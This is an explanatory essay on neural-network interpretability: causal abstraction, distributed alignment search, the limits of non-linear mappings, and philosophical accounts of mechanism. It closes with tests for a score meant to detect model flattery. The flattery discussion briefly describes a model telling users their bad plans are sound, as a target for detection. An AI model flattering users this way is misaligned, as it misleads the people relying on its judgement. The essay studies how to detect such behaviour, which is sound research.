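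One of their examples shows how exact a law about the whole network can be. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *c*, the loss is about *cw*²/2, where *w* is the distance from the bottom, and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes *w* to (1 − η*c*)*w*. If η is 0.1 and *c* is 15, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so *w* shrinks toward zero. If *c* is 25, each step multiplies *w* by −1.5, so it swings further from zero. The boundary is at *c* = 2/η, or 20. When researchers train networks on the whole dataset at every step, the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists can now explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

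Theorists have worked out how training settings such as the step size should change with a network's width, so developers can tune these settings on small models and carry them over to large ones. But nobody can yet predict the exponents of the scaling laws for realistic networks from the data and the architecture, so the laws are patterns that have been measured but have no agreed explanation.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They don't present their theory as a replacement for mechanistic interpretability, and they expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level" to answer important questions about meaning by itself.

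A pattern across the whole network need not be closer to behaviour than a circuit is. The curvature of the loss, for example, is a property of the whole network, but it has less to do with how a model represents "Paris" than a single well-chosen direction does.

The theory could still help settle whether knowledge has a location. Simon and colleagues list locality, the idea that features and circuits belong to particular subsets of components, as one of the assumptions in interpretability research that a theory of learning should test. Ideally, researchers could use the theory to predict from the data and the training method whether a network will develop compact circuits or spread a computation widely. Gao and colleagues' sparse models suggest that the training method makes a large difference.

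### One answer among a trillion tokens

None of these laws explains why a model answers "Paris" to a question about the Eiffel Tower. Suppose the fact comes up 1,000 times in a trillion tokens, and a change to the model lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 0.1% in each case. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 6.8 nats, but the average loss rises by less than a hundred-millionth of a nat. A scaling law would fit the model equally well before and after the change. The local learning coefficient is unlikely to help either, since Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up as separate stages.

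Susceptibilities come closer to explaining particular answers. Baker and colleagues point out that one special case is a form of influence function, which estimates how giving more weight to one training example would change the loss on one test question. In principle, a researcher could use this to find the training passages that the model's answer about the tower depends on most.

That would explain where the answer came from, but not how the model produces it. In the "Mrs Potter" example, the course of training explains why a model makes this kind of mistake after about five billion tokens and not before. But to explain why the model predicted "Dursley" in this sentence, one has to follow the induction head back to the earlier "Mrs".

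## What would count as explaining a model by its patterns?

The "Mrs Potter" mistake can be described without mentioning attention heads. The model predicts that whatever followed a word last time will follow it again. This short rule also predicts similar mistakes in other texts, but it describes only behaviour, which many different mechanisms could produce. An explanation by patterns must also describe what happens inside the network, without listing all the components. Philosophers and researchers have proposed several standards for judging such explanations, but most are too easy to meet.

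### A glider on a grid

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. *The Existence of Software* gives the rule for updating them at every tick. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. One pattern of five cells that are on, called a glider, reappears after four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. The pattern moves across the grid, while the cells stay in place and switch on and off.

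Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used this game to argue that patterns can be real. By his standard, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than a cell-by-cell list. Suppose a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains only one glider. Listing every cell takes a million bits. Giving the glider's position takes about 20 bits, and giving which of its 16 possible forms it has takes another four. The shorter description also allows prediction with much less computation. To find the glider after 400 ticks, one can move it 100 squares along its diagonal instead of updating a million cells 400 times.

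This prediction fails if the glider hits something. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the possible disturbances into those a glider survives and those that destroy it. Similarly, a researcher who summarises a network's activations as an honesty score would ideally know which prompts make the score stop tracking honesty.

Dennett allowed for imperfect patterns. Two people can describe the same data differently, one with a simpler pattern and more errors, and both descriptions can be worth using. That suits neural networks, where nearly every summary has exceptions. But compression and prediction are too weak a standard for explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, yet pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. A number calculated from activations could likewise predict a model's behavior without causing it. If two programs sort lists by different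 methods but always return the same result, a pattern in their outputs can't show which method either uses.

### Can a summary beat the details?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a standard that includes cause and effect. They argued that a coarse description of a system can sometimes capture its causes better than a detailed one, which they call causal emergence. Their measure is effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and works out how much the choice reveals about the next state:

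effective information = *H*(next state) − average *H*(next state, given the chosen state)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to one of those three at random, and once in D it stays there. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the chosen state leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state for A, B and C and none for D, an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

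If we treat A, B and C as a single state, the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses each state half the time, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the choice removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, up from 0.81 bits, apparently because grouping the states removed the randomness.

Critics object that the result depends on the assumed distribution of interventions. The experimenter chose D a quarter of the time before the grouping and half the time after it. Keeping the choices the same removes the difference:

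| How often the experimenter chooses A, B, C and D | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Grouping states can only discard information, so with the same interventions the coarse description can never do better than the detailed one. In this example it does equally well with half as many states. That is a good reason to use it, but it has no extra causal power. The choice of distribution over interventions is even harder to justify for a language model, because setting every combination of activations equally often would mostly produce states that no text ever causes.

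### Swapping a sum inside a network

Causal abstraction compares a network with a proposed algorithm by making the same change to both. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, and that a certain group of activations carries *a* + *b*. An interchange intervention tests this:

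1. Run the network on the base input 1, 2, 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on the source input 4, 5, 6, and save the activations that supposedly carry *a* + *b*. They should now stand for 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace those activations with the saved ones.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and answers 12. If it still answers 6, nothing later in the network depends on the difference between the old and new activations. The procedure is the same as activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the exact answer for each swap.

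An answer of 12 isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis, though. If the activations carried *a* and *c* instead, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 6, which is also 12. A source input of 4, 6, 9 separates the possibilities better.

| What the swapped activations carry | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 10 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 |
| *a* and *b* | 12 | 13 |
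| *a* and *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* and *c* | 12 | 16 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The full standard is that, for every allowed change,

translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

where the translation turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables. When this holds, one can answer "what if" questions about the network by thinking about the much simpler algorithm. It doesn't make the algorithm the only one that fits, as Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

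*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At any layer, the model might have added nothing yet, added one of the three possible pairs, or added all three numbers. Each possibility is a separate algorithm, so researchers can follow the calculation through the network by measuring how well each one fits at every layer.

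The search for a responsible component can use the same standard. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through chosen components. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that this method is a special case of the standard, in which the algorithm has only an input, one intermediate step and an output.

### A sum spread over many neurons

The state that carries *a* + *b* may not have any neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how to find such a state, starting with a network of two neurons. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1:

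*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

answer "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8

For the input (0, 1), the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60, so the answer is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

Suppose a researcher thinks the first neuron carries the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input should make the answer "true". But swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

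The hypothesis was right about the algorithm but wrong about the units. Apart from rounding, the combination 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ always equals the first input, and −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ the second. Swapping the first combination while holding the second fixed changes the two neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer becomes "true". These combinations are the neurons' axes turned by 20 degrees.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a large layer in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it by training. They call the method distributed alignment search:

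1. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, and reserve some of the rotated coordinates for *a* + *b*.
2. Swap only those coordinates between two runs, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. Leave the network's weights alone.
4. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, where the remaining coordinates hold activity irrelevant to the algorithm. In the original method, researchers must choose how many coordinates to reserve. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) sets the number through training and applies the method to the language model Alpaca.

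Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a puzzle from psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output true if both pairs match or both differ, and false otherwise. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a trained network with 16 neurons per layer, the best learned rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00. A search through groups of whole neurons reached 0.60, and the whole-neuron arrangement closest to the rotation reached 0.73. Guessing would give 0.50. These figures come from the data used to train the rotation, so they don't show how well it would do on new pairs.

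Even so, this result is close to what supporters of pattern-level explanation need. The comparisons are spread over shared neurons, but a three-step algorithm still predicts what happens when someone changes them. People who explain models by locating the responsible part can also cite this result as support, as they can with steering directions.

Even perfect accuracy can mislead, because swapping a state that carries the sum *a* + *b* has the same effect as swapping two states that carry *a* and *b* separately. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by trying to split the states they had found. In the puzzle network, they couldn't recover the first object from the state for "the first pair matches", so the network seemed to have computed the comparison itself. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a state that seemed to carry the relation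 between two words, such as "taxi" and "car". That state split almost perfectly into one state for each word, so it held the two words separately rather than their relation.

### The mapping can do the work

The basic idea of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that the activations in each layer still determine what the input was, and that for any output, some setting of those activations would produce it.

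A lookup table shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a network answers correctly but never computes *a* + *b* as a separate step. Someone lists its activations for all 1,000 inputs made from three whole numbers from 1 to 10, and writes the values of *a* + *b* and *c* beside each entry. In the swap described earlier, both values are 3 for the base input, and *a* + *b* is changed to 9. The person looks up an entry marked 9 and 3, such as the one for 4, 5, 3, and puts those activations into the network. The network answers 12, as predicted, but the person did the first addition when making the table.

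Philosophers have long had this worry. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some mapping between a machine's states and the program's states, almost any physical object runs almost any program. The new theorem shows that a causal definition prevents this only if it also restricts the mapping, though many philosophers had hoped that a causal definition would be enough.

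To test whether such mappings can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a flexible neural network that can be run in reverse. On the matching-pairs puzzle, this gave over 80% accuracy for networks with random weights. For the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", their algorithm only checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible mapping matched this algorithm almost perfectly to a Pythia model with 410 million parameters before training and throughout it, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

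Flexible mappings also changed where the algorithm seemed to be. With rotations, the comparisons in the puzzle network were easy to find in the first layer and much harder in the third, but with flexible mappings they could be found almost perfectly in every layer. A claim about which layer computes something can therefore depend on the mapping as well as the network.

Restricting researchers to rotations would only partly solve the problem. Geiger and colleagues had no success with rotations on small random networks, but accuracy rose when the layer was far larger than the input. The restriction could also rule out real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no rotation can separate.

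One result suggests that testing mappings on new names is a better way to tell the cases apart. The flexible mappings worked on test sentences with familiar names but did badly on names absent from their training data. An algorithm for choosing the right name should work for any name, so a mapping that fails on new ones has probably learned about the examples rather than the algorithm.

### What the evidence has to rule out

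Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a similar conclusion. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm even when the mapping is contrived, but they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. An explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. A child might solve the matching-pairs puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair first. If that child can also tell up from down, they should be able to solve the puzzle with arrows. A child who couldn't was probably using a narrower method.

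They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who make such predictions for language models. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers. The price can be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which makes no difference to the comparison but could confuse a model. Locating the relevant variables with only linear mappings helped predict how well the model would do on changed versions of a task.

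Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, would restrict the claims as well as the mappings. They use a ladder of three kinds of evidence, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, the claims would be:

- Association: these activations predict whether the model refuses.
- Intervention: changing these activations changes how often it refuses on the tested prompts.
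- Counterfactual: on this prompt, where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the claims below it in the list. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. They judged the wording partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean half the findings were wrong.

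They also want researchers to say which rival explanations their data can't rule out. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if every flattering answer in a dataset is also long, researchers can't use the dataset to tell a direction for flattery from one for length. To separate the two, they need short flattering answers and long blunt ones. A bigger model or more examples of the same kind won't help.

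How much an explanation must rule out depends on its purpose. Detecting flattery may only require separating flattering answers from the rest. Steering a model away from flattery requires isolating the group of dimensions involved, and editing a piece of knowledge may require isolating each element. It is sensible to compare patterns with smaller units by purpose, because neither has to be better for every purpose. However, mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data vary, and those assumptions are hard to check for a language model's training text.

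### Organisation is part of the explanation

Philosophers of science have studied a closely related problem in biology. They define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treated dividing a system into parts and assigning each part a job as strategies that can fail. When the first division fails, scientists can divide the system differently or look for an explanation in how the parts are connected.

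Carl Craver added a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the whole's behavior, and making the whole perform that behavior should change the part. A computer's power supply fails the second half of the test as a part of a chess program, because unplugging it stops the program but playing chess hardly affects the voltage. The heads that copy "Mary" pass both halves. Interfering with them affects the answer, and giving the model a sentence with a repeated name changes what they attend to. The test is imperfect because starting a task also changes many parts that merely react to it, but it requires researchers to study the parts and the whole together.

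In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this account to neural networks. They use Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up", which means studying a system's parts, its connections and the larger system it belongs to. A biologist can explain an organ by its cells and a cell by its molecules, and neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore see no need to find one correct way to divide a network. They also think interpretability researchers can reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism, since a mechanism can have large parts.

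On this view, a flattery score could describe one part of a mechanism, but it wouldn't be a mechanism by itself.

An experiment on mice shows how much a system's organisation can add to an explanation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a region of motor cortex that is active while a mouse waits to make a movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the region on one side of the brain, its activity was disturbed but soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the wait ended. So the two sides are connected modules, and either can keep the plan and restore it in the other. An explanation that located the plan on one side would be wrong, and one that only called it distributed would leave out this organisation.

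Hu and colleagues propose rules for drawing conclusions from such experiments, instead of a limit on mappings. Under these rules, researchers should treat the choice between neurons, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis. They should then show that the network uses the information, find out what each part does with it, and test how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should check what stays the same in other networks or under other conditions, and return to the first question if the answer is surprising. At every stage, they should ask how their measurement method affected the result.

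Checking what stays the same sometimes favours explaining a model by its patterns. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can change when a sparse autoencoder is retrained, while the larger subspaces they occupy stay much the same. They also cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, even though different components carried it out. In such cases, an explanation that names the components is more detailed but applies to fewer networks.

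### Usefulness and understanding

Another response is to judge an explanation by whether it is useful instead of whether it is correct. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this pragmatic approach in late 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose a measurable task that would bring them closer to a real goal, and judge their methods by the results. A method that finds attractive features but doesn't help with the task would get little credit.

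This protects well against self-deception. Random networks can produce readable features, but a meaningless flattery score is less likely to help developers catch flattery they would otherwise have missed. The approach is also fair to both sides, because it doesn't assume that the useful description will be a circuit, a single direction or a pattern across the whole network.

But usefulness and understanding are different. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. That discovery also helped explain why aspirin can damage the stomach, which doctors could not have learned from its success as a painkiller. Conversely, the account of modular addition is one of the best explanations of a neural network we have, but it has little direct practical use because ordinary software already adds numbers perfectly.

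Joshi and colleagues add that success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail the goal. A flattery detector that responds to exclamation marks might do well on a test full of enthusiastic praise, then miss a model that calmly tells users their bad plans are sound. Adding calm flattery to the test, as a pragmatist might suggest, would fix this problem, but only because someone had thought of it. Knowing what the detector responds to would help developers anticipate failures that no test covers yet.

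### Five tests for a flattery score

Suppose a researcher reduces a model's activations to one number and claims that it explains when the model will flatter its users. The following tests would show how far to believe the claim:

1. Try new inputs. Fix the method for calculating the score, then use it to predict flattery on subjects, languages and kinds of conversation that played no part in finding it.
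2. Intervene. Raise and lower the score within its normal range, and swap it between conversations. Flattery should change by the predicted amount, while unrelated abilities should stay the same.
3. Run controls. Repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, and compare the score with random directions and with scores trained on shuffled labels. If these do nearly as well, the method deserves the credit, not the explanation.
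4. Look for rare cases. Search for conversations in which the score is low but the model flatters anyway, especially where flattery could do serious harm. Report these separately, because an average can hide them.
5. Measure the gain over a simpler description. "The model flatters people who have just stated an opinion" requires no access to the activations. If this rule predicts flattery just as well, the score hasn't yet added anything to the explanation.
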